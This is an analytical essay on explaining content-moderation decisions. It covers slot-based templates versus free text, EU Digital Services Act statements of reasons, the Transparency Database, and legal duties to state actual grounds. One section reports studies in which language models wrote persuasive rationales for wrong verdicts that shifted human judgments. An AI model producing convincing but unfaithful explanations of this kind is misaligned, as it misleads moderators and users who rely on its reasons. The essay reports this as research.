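> If your post had not contained the words "are parasites", we would have left it up. We found no sign that you were rejecting the comparison.

In a system that decides from the tuple, replay supplies the first sentence and the empty slot for negative stance supplies the second. Both sentences make the notice more useful to the author, who learns what she could change and what to say if the system missed her irony.

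The machining result may not carry over fully to content moderation. Its records consist of measurements and calculated values, whereas moderators may have to judge whether a post is sarcastic. The researchers also had engineers rate how confident they would feel about replacing a tool, but didn't test whether the engineers would have made better decisions.

A bare template can also disappoint readers in moderation. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) showed 15 AI researchers abusive and neutral texts with reference explanations built from a template. For abusive texts, the explanations only identified hateful words in the text or stated its implied meaning. The participants did not rate 38.55% of these explanations as good. Free-form text disappointed them too. After they had seen explanations by four language models, their average ratings of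 such explanations fell by 47.78% for usefulness and 64.32% for trustworthiness. The models were small and are now obsolete, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about current models.

### What slots express badly

The Snapchat moderators told Calabrese and colleagues that slang, unknown words and symbols, and a lack of cultural context usually make them unsure about a post. Tagging a word doesn't help someone who has never seen it before. This supports the claim that hard cases need more than easy ones, but what they need varies. The examples below are invented unless they name a source.

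A sarcastic post might read, "Oh sure, immigrants are parasites. Tell that to the nurse who saved my dad." An extractor could put "Oh sure" in the slot for negative stance, and the post would stay up. But the same two words could open a sincere post. The clash between the two sentences reveals the sarcasm, and a slot that holds a few copied words can't express it. A free-form rationale easily can, as in "The author mentions the nurse to show that the insult is false." But a model may still get it wrong. Logical errors were the most common kind that Di Bonaventura's participants noticed, especially with sarcasm and self-deprecating humour.

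Implied meaning is harder still, because the post may not state the offensive claim. If a post says "Funny how our bikes started disappearing the week the Lutherans moved in," a notice could quote "our bikes started disappearing" as a derogatory opinion about Lutherans, but a puzzled reader would learn more from "The post implies that Lutherans steal." For this reason, some datasets of implicit hate record a written statement of the implied meaning instead of a marked passage. A slot can hold such a statement, but a model then has to write it, and the program can no longer check that the words come from the post.

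Sometimes several posts break a rule only when taken together. If 40 accounts each reply "Nice house" to the same woman after someone publishes her address, no single reply contains a violation that an explanation could quote. A tuple could include slots for the number of replies, the period and the post with the address. A template could then print, "Your reply was one of 40 similar replies to this user within an hour." Templates can include such context only if their designers anticipated it and created slots for it.

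A post can also seem to break more than one rule. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) includes a post that describes refugees as an infestation and ends "Get them out." The study classifies it as incitement to hatred under German law, with public incitement to crime as a plausible but wrong alternative. A template with one slot for the rule would name one offence and not show that another came close. A second slot could easily name the runner-up, but explaining why one rule fits better is harder unless the policy ranks the rules or specifies when an exception applies.

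Templates are therefore bad at explaining whatever their designers left out. This doesn't mean that they explain hard cases worse in general, since some hard cases only need another slot. For sarcasm and implied meaning, free text has an advantage, provided that it is correct or that readers notice when it isn't.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Early evidence on whether readers notice comes from Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. They took 100 tweets and had GPT-3 explain why each was hateful and also why it was not, whichever was true. One tweet said, "maybe ban the nazis before u wanna worry about me tweeting". Asked why this was hateful, GPT-3 replied that it played down the severity of Nazi ideology. In all, 2,400 crowdworkers took part, and different people saw each version. Their average ratings,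 from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), were:

| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

A one-sided explanation for the wrong answer moved the average by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, and showing both sides removed almost all of the shift. Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets. That figure is less certain because it counts tweets where the majority verdict of three people who saw an explanation differed from that of three others who saw none, and some verdicts would have differed anyway with different people.

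Longer explanations also had a drawback, since a reader who stops halfway through a balanced explanation sees only one side. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step for both sides, the text averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 participants didn't scroll to the end.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, but Sekwenz and colleagues found a similar effect with a more realistic task. They analysed the answers of 450 people in Germany who had used a form modelled on Facebook's for reporting illegal content. Each participant read 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post broke. A third of them had no help. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, without a recommendation. For everyone who had help, the AI was right about one illegal post and deliberately wrong about the other. The shares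 who chose the correct provision were:

| AI output | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI was wrong, more than half of the people given a single suggestion chose a wrong provision. Arguments for and against helped most when the error was plausible, such as when the AI suggested incitement to crime for the post about refugees. When the suggestion was legally irrelevant, people spotted the mistake more often without the arguments.

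The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. Taken at face value, it allows a rough calculation of which design is better. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the single suggestion gives more correct reports only if

4.7 × (1 − *e*) > 28 × *e*

This is true when *e* is below about 14%. Many moderation systems would be above that, given how often extractors get some slot wrong. The arguments also took longer to use, with a median time of 236 seconds instead of 204 when the AI output was correct.

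Sekwenz and colleagues test the accuracy of the two assisted groups only against each other, so the results don't show whether either kind of help is better than none. Help also didn't make people better at giving reasons themselves. The abstract says that a single suggestion can worsen the reasons people write, but the ratings don't support this. The three groups' ratings did not differ significantly, and the unaided group scored slightly lower than the one with a single suggestion.

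Neither experiment used templates. But a notice that cites one rule and the words that broke it resembles a single suggestion with a rationale, even if a program filled it in. And a template can present both sides. For the sarcastic post about immigrants, it might show a moderator:

> For removal: "are parasites" is a dehumanising comparison about "immigrants". Against removal: "Oh sure" may reject the comparison.

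The Snapchat moderators did not become less accurate when the tags were wrong. This may be because they were professionals, or because tags point to words without giving an argument for a conclusion. An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by giving the same moderators a wrong tag on one post and a wrong paragraph on another.

Readers may not want the kind of explanation that would help them catch errors. In a survey of 15 researchers by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, 73% wanted explanations that agree with human reasoning, and only 20% wanted ones that agree with the model's. One hoped an explanation would "be helpful to me and guide my own reasoning". That wish makes sense when a post contains slang the reader doesn't know, but if the model removed the post for a bizarre reason, an explanation that sounds human will hide that reason.

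### What authors do after a removal

For readers whose own posts were removed, researchers can observe whether they break the rules again. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to link removal explanations to users' later submissions and removals. The explanations often taught users a community's norms. Jhaver and colleagues conclude that educating users can improve a community more than punishing them does. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that explanations make users less likely to break rules in future.

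*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts was removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. However, users can consider a removal fair without understanding the reason for it, and a convincing but false reason might also make it seem fair.

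In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) studied about 11.8 million removal messages that Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. They estimated how likely each user was to comply afterwards, which meant not posting far less than before and not having unusually many further posts removed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance was 0.078 higher after a bot's message than after one from a shared moderator account, and 0.045 higher than after one from an individual moderator.

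Bots usually post text that somebody wrote in advance, so this is some evidence that fixed wording doesn't put users off. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users see a bot's message as impersonal enforcement of a rule rather than a judgement of them. But the gap may also arise because bots handle clearer violations. It appeared for every type of violation in the data, but moderators may leave the obvious cases of each type to bots.

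Long, elaborate messages were also associated with more repeat violations, especially when the removed content was harmful or illegal. Messages that gave causes ("because", "therefore") were associated with fewer. Messages that linked their points logically were associated with fewer repeat violations of formatting rules but more after account problems, perhaps because users can easily correct a post's format. These findings favour a short notice with a specific reason, which a slot-filled template can provide. But they are only correlations, and moderators may write at length to users they expect trouble from. Because everyone in the data had received a message, the study also can't show whether an explanation works better than sending no message.

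Fewer removals also don't prove that users have understood a rule. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes an experiment on Reddit that showed users relevant rules before they posted. Removals by AutoModerator, Reddit's automatic filter, fell by 34.9%, but human moderators were 17.7% more likely to remove the posts these users submitted. The researchers suspect that some users gave up on forbidden posts, while others changed the wording just enough to get past the filter. If so, the second group learned to predict the filter's decisions, which counts as interpretability under the definition above but isn't what the moderators wanted them to learn. A notice that quotes the exact words behind a removal could also teach users to evade the filter.

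### Adding what the slots leave out

Designers can keep the template and still give readers some of what free text offers, for example by letting a slot take the value "unknown". The notice for the sarcastic post could then read, "We could not tell whether you were rejecting the comparison." The author would know which question to answer in an appeal, but might not if the notice presented a guess as a finding. This works only if the extractor detects when it lacks the information to fill a slot, and the models tested in *RuleSafe-VL* were much worse at this than people.

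An "unknown" value makes the tuple slightly less reproducible, because it adds a boundary. Suppose that an extractor's scores for a slot are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a rerun can move a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. With a single threshold at 0.5, about 2% of posts are close enough for the value to change. If scores between 0.4 and 0.6 count as "unknown", there are two thresholds, and about 4% of posts are close to one of them. But those changes are less serious. No post can go from "yes" to "no" on a rerun, and if the platform sends every "unknown" to a person, numerical noise alone no longer decides between removing a post and keeping it. (The person's judgement may vary too, of course.)

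A second option is a free-text field that the notice marks as commentary. Calabrese and colleagues suggest combining structured explanations with free text for complex posts, which they expect to improve moderators' accuracy but not their speed. A model could use the field to explain a slang term or spell out what a post implies:

> Rule: derogatory opinions. Target: "the Lutherans". Words: "our bikes started disappearing". Commentary (written by a language model, not used in the decision): The post suggests that the new neighbours are thieves.

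The tuple, the decision and the fixed text stay as reproducible as before. Only the commentary may change between runs, and an auditor can leave it out when comparing them. The platform must still make sure that the label is true. If the decision rule uses the commentary, any change in its wording can affect the outcome. If the rule doesn't use it, the commentary may contain the only sentence that makes sense of the removal, even though that sentence played no part in the decision. In this example, the extractor probably reacted to the implied accusation, so it would be more honest to give the accusation a slot and accept that the slot's wording will vary.

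Commentary can also persuade readers. Given the GPT-3 results, a platform should be reluctant to show moderators a fluent paragraph in favour of one answer, however the paragraph is labelled. Background information, such as what a slang term means in different communities, is safer but not harmless, since GPT-3's neutral-sounding descriptions of a tweet's context also changed some verdicts.

Finally, a language model can paraphrase the tuple while a program checks the result. In Chen and colleagues' system, a script compared every number and categorical statement in a report with the record. Of 552 reports, 550 passed, and the other two were in a format the script couldn't read. The instructions mattered a great deal. When the model received the same record with only a brief request for a report, it got all the facts right in only 126 cases.

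Checking a paraphrase is harder in moderation. A script can confirm that it names the right rule, target and quoted words, but can't easily determine whether a paraphrase such as "portrays immigrants as a burden on society" goes beyond the original "are parasites". A second language model could check that, but its results may also change between runs. If the check fails, the program should print the ordinary template instead.

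With paraphrasing, the same tuple is no longer guaranteed to produce the same text. Chen and colleagues ran each record only once, so they didn't measure how much the wording would vary. A platform that paraphrases has to store the text it sent, because it may not be able to regenerate it. Chen and colleagues' model also took about ten seconds per report, while a template took less than a hundredth of a second. The delay hardly matters for a notice to an author, but it matters for a moderator who spends 18 seconds on a post, unless the system prepares the text beforehand.

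Automatically choosing the best of several paraphrases carries another risk. Developers often use a reward model, which scores texts by how good people would probably find them. In *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose reward models gave lower scores to explanations of offensive posts when the explanations included more context. These explanations were often more offensive because they spelled out the stereotype. A platform that let such a model choose would tend to send "Your post contains harmful generalisations" instead of "Your post suggests that Lutherans steal", and the user would find the decision harder to contest.

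## When a standard-form reason counts as a reason in law

EU law gives users a right to a reason they can contest, but platforms don't have to write each reason individually. A template-based notice can be legally adequate if it is specific to the case, faithful to the decision and usable in an appeal.

A notice can meet some of these conditions and fail others. "We removed your post after our own investigation" may be true, but it would fit millions of other posts. A notice that quotes "are parasites" is specific, but it gives the wrong reason if a classifier removed the post for the insult in its second sentence. "Your post scored 0.93" may be specific and true, but the author can't answer it without knowing what the score measures.

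### What a statement of reasons must contain

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a statement of reasons whenever a platform restricts a user's content or account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, list the minimum contents:

- the restriction, including where it applies and for how long
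- the facts and circumstances behind it, including whether it followed a report or the platform's own investigation
- whether software detected the content or made the decision
- for illegal content, the legal ground and why the content falls under it
- for content that breaks the platform's terms, the clause and why the content breaks it
- how the user can contest the decision

The information must also be easy to understand and as precise and specific as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, so that the user can make effective use of the appeal routes. A notice therefore falls short if it names the right rule but does not explain why the post breaks it.

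Article 17 is less explicit about whether the stated reason must be the actual reason for the decision. It requires the platform to give the facts and circumstances "relied on" in the decision. On a natural reading, a platform did not rely on a ground that an extractor found after a classifier had removed the post, however well that ground fits. But the article doesn't define the phrase or require the platform to prove that the stated facts affected the decision.

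### A public database of evidence tuples

Platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. When Kaushal and colleagues examined its structure in January 2024, it had 33 fields about the moderated content and the decision. For 23 of them, platforms chose from fixed options, and the other 10 took free text. Each entry is thus an evidence tuple. For the post "Immigrants are parasites", some of the fields might look like this (the values are invented):

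| Field | What it accepts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Listed options | Content removed |
| Type of ground | Illegal, or contrary to the terms | Contrary to the terms |
| Clause of the terms | Up to 500 characters | Rule 4.2, dehumanising comparisons |
| Why the content breaks it | Up to 2,000 characters | "are parasites" refers to immigrants |
| Facts and circumstances relied on | Up to 5,000 characters | Another user reported the post |
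| Automated detection | Yes or no | No |
| Automated decision | Not, partially or fully | Fully |

Unlike the tuples in PLEAD, this form has no separate slots for the target, the protected characteristic or the offending words, so a platform can report them only in free text. The fixed fields mostly describe the procedure, such as who noticed the post and what happened to it. The quality of the reason therefore depends on the free-text fields, which a platform can fill with almost anything.

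The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that free text lets platforms describe in their own words why content is illegal or what led to a decision. It also says that the database leaves out appeal options, because they matter only to the person who receives the statement, and the moderated content. Nobody can therefore use the database alone to check whether a statement is grounded in the post.

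### The same sentence in almost every case

Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements that platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. The field for facts and circumstances was the only free-text field required in every statement. In 98.5% of TikTok's statements, it contained the sentence "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations." Google Shopping used one standard text in 99.5% of its statements. That text listed kinds of information the company takes into account, such as product data, website quality and past violations, without identifying which had mattered. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences, one for content and one for accounts, and both reported only a violation of the terms.

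Information theory gives a rough measure of how little a reader learns from such a sentence. A message that appears with probability *p* carries −log₂(*p*) bits of information, so TikTok's sentence, with a probability of 0.985, carries about 0.02 bits. The company's entries in the field for the clause were more informative. About 8% of its statements cited hate speech and hateful behaviour, which carries about 3.6 bits. But another 26% cited only "Community Guidelines", and neither entry identifies the words at issue.

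These statements could be informative even with fixed wording. Kaushal and colleagues found more specific reasons at the shopping platform AliExpress, such as that a seller had selected the wrong brand name for a product. That sentence could easily come from a template with a gap for the product number. The seller learns what to correct, whereas a TikTok user learns only that the company acted without a report from someone else.

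The public entry may be vaguer than the notice the user received. Platforms have to remove personal data before submission, and a quotation from a post can identify its author. A cautious platform might therefore quote the words "are parasites" in its notice to the author but send the database a generic sentence. The studies of the database can't rule this out. However, privacy doesn't explain why the optional field for a link to the relevant law or terms was empty 99.9% of the time, since such a link identifies nobody.

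In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) found similar gaps in all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. No platform filled in the optional field for the content's language. About 83% of YouTube's statements had a keyword for the type of violation, but it was always "other" because the company had not finished matching its own categories to the database's.

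Some fields also contained values that didn't match their labels. Snapchat attributed several hundred statements to reports by trusted flaggers, organisations that EU countries appoint to report illegal content, before any country had appointed one. Snapchat already ran its own programme under the same name, and apparently used the database's option for that. The mistake was probably innocent, but it shows that even a field with fixed options can mislead if the platform and the reader define them differently.

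Papaevangelou and Votta's *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) reached a similar verdict on the grounds cited in 439 million statements from the first four months. Platforms cited grounds mechanically, giving little useful information. The researchers point to an earlier proposal that each statement should, where possible, link to the content or otherwise identify it. Outsiders could then check the stated grounds against posts that remain accessible, though removed posts would usually need a separate, protected archive.

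### When two records of the same decisions disagree

Platforms also publish transparency reports, which give moderation totals over a longer period. Researchers can check the database against these totals without seeing any posts.

The first comparisons found large contradictions, especially about automation. TikTok reported that 45% of its removals of non-advertising content were automated, while Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci found 95% in the database for a partly overlapping period. X reported that software had carried out 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of those on accounts. In the database, however, X marked every statement as involving no automation and always gave the day the content appeared as the decision date. The researchers consider this very implausible.

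Meta's records conflicted more subtly. Its reports described removals by software without human involvement, but none of its statements listed a decision as fully automated. Meta may have labelled these decisions "partially" automated because people later check samples of the software's work. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that label because nobody reviews the post when the system acts on it. Their definition is more useful to a post's author who is deciding whether to ask for a human review.

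From July 2025, the EU required platforms to use a common format for their reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first such reports with all 630 million statements that the same eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. Among other things, they counted actions that a platform had taken on its own initiative because of its terms. The two totals should be the same:

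| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, without advertising | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |

YouTube's report contained about 176 times as many actions as its statements did. X reported 20.87 million such actions and submitted no statements for them. If the reports are right, millions of decisions are missing from the public record, although the affected users may still have received notices.

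TikTok's two figures for automation were much closer by then, but other platforms' figures still conflicted. Pinterest's statements listed 99% of its cases as found without automation and decided with partial automation, while its report showed very high levels of full automation. For advertising on YouTube, the two sources gave similar totals for actions (48.98 and 48.25 million) but different numbers of automated actions.

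The researchers measured such gaps with Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*h* = |2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂|

The value of *h* ranges from 0, when the two proportions are equal, to π (about 3.14), when one is 0% and the other is 100%. YouTube's advertising had an *h* of 1.5, which is the gap between, for example, 50% and 99.9%.

Even the type of ground can depend on how a company fills in its forms. LinkedIn and Pinterest said they record content under their terms when it breaks both the law and the terms. Snapchat instead marked the overlap in the field provided for it in 28.9% of the relevant cases. Two platforms could therefore remove the same illegal threat for the same reasons but record different grounds in the database.

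Trujillo and colleagues suggest that platforms may prepare the database entries and the reports through partly separate processes. X is the clearest example, with the worst rating of the eight for its database entries and one of the best for its report. A separate process for writing statements could make them less faithful, because it might assign a reason afterwards from a default value or a broad category instead of using what the moderation system recorded. The discrepancies make it unsafe to assume that a statement copies the decision log, though they don't prove that any platform assigns reasons this way.

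When two records of the same decisions disagree, at least one is wrong or they use different definitions. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a platform could produce both records from the same faulty log. Neither record reveals the cause of a decision. A platform that decides from an evidence tuple and one that decides first and looks for a ground afterwards could both truthfully enter "contrary to the terms" and "fully automated" in every statement, and the totals from each platform's statements could exactly match its reports.

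The Commission discussed some of these problems with very large platforms, search engines and national regulators on 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the topics included inconsistencies between the two instruments, the labels for violations and the quality of the data. The participants committed to cooperating and publishing the most accurate data possible, but the announcement contains no new rule. More accurate entries would make the database better for counting decisions, though a regulator would still need the platform's logs or a replay to find out why a particular post came down.

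### Adding the policy clause afterwards

Because many statements are vague, researchers have tried to make them more informative with language models. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci describe two such projects. Aspromonte and colleagues (2024) used several cooperating language models to link statements to the relevant sections of a platform's terms. Eßer and Spanakis (2025) tested search methods and language models on the same task, using statements from TikTok.

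Such links could let a user whose statement cites only "hate speech" read the actual clause, and could show researchers which parts of a long policy a platform seems to enforce most. If a system finds no matching clause, or five equally good ones, the statement was probably too vague.

But the link explains the policy rather than the decision, because the linking model matches the statement to the terms without access to what the moderator or classifier did. Suppose a platform removes one post for a dehumanising comparison and another for a threat, and submits identical statements that cite "hate speech". A linking system with fixed settings has to return the same clause for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. A better language model wouldn't help, because its input would still lack the information that distinguishes the two cases.

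A platform that printed the clause in a notice as the reason for the removal would be giving a post-hoc rationalisation. An accurate heading would be "The rule that best matches this statement". It would be simpler for the platform to store the clause when it makes the decision.

### Laws that require the actual grounds

Other areas of law distinguish more explicitly than Article 17 between a reason that fits a decision and the reason that someone acted on.

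In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. Neither a general description of how credit scoring works nor a complex formula that she couldn't understand would be enough.

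The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. In moderation, a replay could give this kind of information about a post, provided it reruns the component that made the decision.

This right covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing an account that someone needs for work probably qualifies, while the removal of one joke may not. The user also has to ask for the information, whereas a platform should send a statement of reasons without being asked.

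The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, drafted guidance in 2025 on how these rules apply to moderation. *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR Quo Vadis*, a Mondaq commentary on the draft, reports that removing content or suspending an account may count as a solely automated decision. The board also warned in the draft that on a very large platform, even a small error rate can affect tens of thousands of people.

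The EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September 2026. During the consultation, businesses had objected to applying the restrictions on automated decisions to the removal of illegal content. The EDPB's (2026) report on the consultation explains that the final text recognises moderation as a substantial public interest and treats the Digital Services Act as providing suitable safeguards under the GDPR's exception for automated decisions that a law authorises.

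This makes automated moderation easier to justify, but it shouldn't remove the right to an explanation. The GDPR gives people access to the logic of automated decisions whether or not an exception permits those decisions. The EDPB (2025) also stated in its draft that the DSA's complaint procedure and rules on suspending accounts leave users' GDPR rights intact. A user could therefore appeal a decision under the DSA and ask for its logic under the GDPR.

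The Dutch researcher Danny Mekić did something similar after X restricted the visibility of his account. The restriction came after he posted about a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court decided two cases he had brought. In one, it found X's replies to him too vague to meet Article 17. In the other, it treated the restriction as an automated decision under the GDPR and ordered X to give him more information about it. A user who is told only that their account may have broken some rule has to guess what to deny. Had X named the post and the rule from the start, Mekić could have replied that he was discussing a law against abuse.

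The closest legal parallel to a template with a list of reasons is in US credit law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal policies or a low credit score isn't enough. The law does accept standard text, since Regulation B includes sample forms on which the lender can tick reasons such as insufficient income.

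But the ticked reason has to be one the lender actually used. If none of the listed reasons is accurate, the lender may not tick the closest one and must write in the real reason. The official commentary requires this even if the applicant won't see what the reason has to do with creditworthiness. For example, if the age of a car counted against a loan application, the lender has to name the age of the car.

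Two circulars from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau apply these rules to algorithms. Circular 2022-03 explains that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use a complex model. Circular 2023-03 adds that using the sample form doesn't protect a lender whose real reason isn't on it. Both circulars are only guidance. The requirement to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so the bureau can withdraw the circulars without changing the law, as it did with dozens of guidance documents in May 2025.

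Under a similar rule, if a platform's classifier removed a post about rats because it contained the word "vermin", the platform would have to name that word. The author would then see that the classifier had made a mistake. If the notice instead cited the nearest rule on dehumanising comparisons, she would have to dispute a comparison she never made.

Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, which leaves the same gap as a template slot whose value nobody can explain. The rule also doesn't make the principal reason easy to find. In a points system, a lender can look up which factor lost the applicant the most points. With a neural network, the lender has to estimate the reason, and different methods may give different answers. The duty to be accurate therefore also gives lenders a reason to choose a model whose decisions are easier to trace.

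In American administrative law, courts have to judge an agency's order by the grounds on which the agency acted. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they had bought during its reorganisation, basing the refusal on principles from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court found that those principles didn't support the refusal, and it would not uphold the order on other grounds that the agency offered later.

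The agency then reconsidered the case, reached the same result for reasons of its own, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. The rule therefore allows new reasons, provided the agency makes a new decision based on them. A platform could handle appeals in the same way. If a reviewer finds that a post contains no dehumanising comparison but does contain a threat, the platform should withdraw the first decision and issue a second one with its own notice. Replacing only the reason would leave the author with a decision that nobody had made on the stated ground.

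Recording a reason at the time of the decision doesn't make it true, just as storing an evidence tuple doesn't. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government had stated a reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, but the Supreme Court rejected that reason because the evidence showed it was contrived.

These American rules show that a legal system can allow standard wording and still require the actual reason. They do not bind social media platforms when they moderate posts. Agencies exercise public power and lenders decide who gets credit, so legislators may reasonably demand more of them than of a website that removes a rude comment.

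### The case for standard text

Platforms have good arguments for using templates, starting with volume. The 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 amount to about 3.4 million a day. If a person spent one minute writing each of them, the eight platforms would need more than 7,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day, which Article 17 cannot plausibly be read to require.

The volume of decisions is a reason to automate notices, but not to make them identical. A program that can print "This content was determined to violate terms of use" can also print the rule and the words that the system recorded, with almost no extra work. Recording them accurately is the harder part. If a classifier made the decision without identifying any words, the platform has none it can truthfully cite, and guessing would make the notice worse. For such cases, the honest standard text is "An automated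 system flagged your post, and we have no more specific reason on record." The user could at least use that in an appeal, though it would hardly satisfy Article 17.

Ease of translation is a stronger argument for fixed sentences. A platform can have lawyers and translators check one sentence in every official EU language and then reuse it millions of times. In the statements that Kaushal and colleagues examined, TikTok gave the grounds for violations of its terms in 31 languages. AliExpress, whose reasons were more specific, wrote the grounds almost entirely in Chinese and sometimes paired them with explanations in Spanish. A seller who reads neither language would gain little from the extra detail.

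A template can combine checked translations with details of the case. The program translates the fixed words and leaves the quotation in the language of the post, which the poster can presumably read. Names of targets and protected characteristics are harder, because many languages change a word's ending according to its role in the sentence. Designers can avoid most of the problem by putting these values after a colon, as in "Protected characteristic: religion". This is less elegant than a full sentence but easier to get right in 24 languages.

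Equal treatment is another reason for standard wording. If two people break the same rule in the same way, a platform shouldn't send one a polite explanation and the other a lecture. Fixed text prevents this and makes differences in the recorded grounds easier to find. It doesn't guarantee that the platform treated their posts equally, since a biased classifier could remove one and overlook the other.

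The database can't settle that question either. Papaevangelou and Votta found that platforms applied 99% of the restrictions across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. That figure shows where the restrictions applied, not how often platforms made mistakes, so it isn't evidence of uniform treatment. None of the eight platforms recorded the language of the content, so nobody can use these statements to check whether, for example, Dutch posts fared worse than German ones. Adding a standard field for language would do more for equal treatment than using template sentences does.

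The hardest objection to answer is that giving specific reasons helps people evade the rules. A spammer who learns that a filter reacted to one link will change the link. The Digital Services Act already exempts platforms from sending statements of reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content. For other posts, the risk depends on what the notice reveals. Quoting "are parasites" shows the author which of her words counted, and she could respond by misspelling them. But the rule against dehumanising comparisons has to be public anyway, and an author acting in good faith can't follow it or contest its use without knowing what the platform objected to.

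An author seldom needs thresholds or full lists of banned terms to write an appeal, and these details are more useful to someone trying to evade a filter. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that a company wanting to protect a trade secret must submit the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much of it the person concerned may see. A platform could similarly give the author the rule and the words that counted towards the decision, and disclose the threshold only to an auditor.
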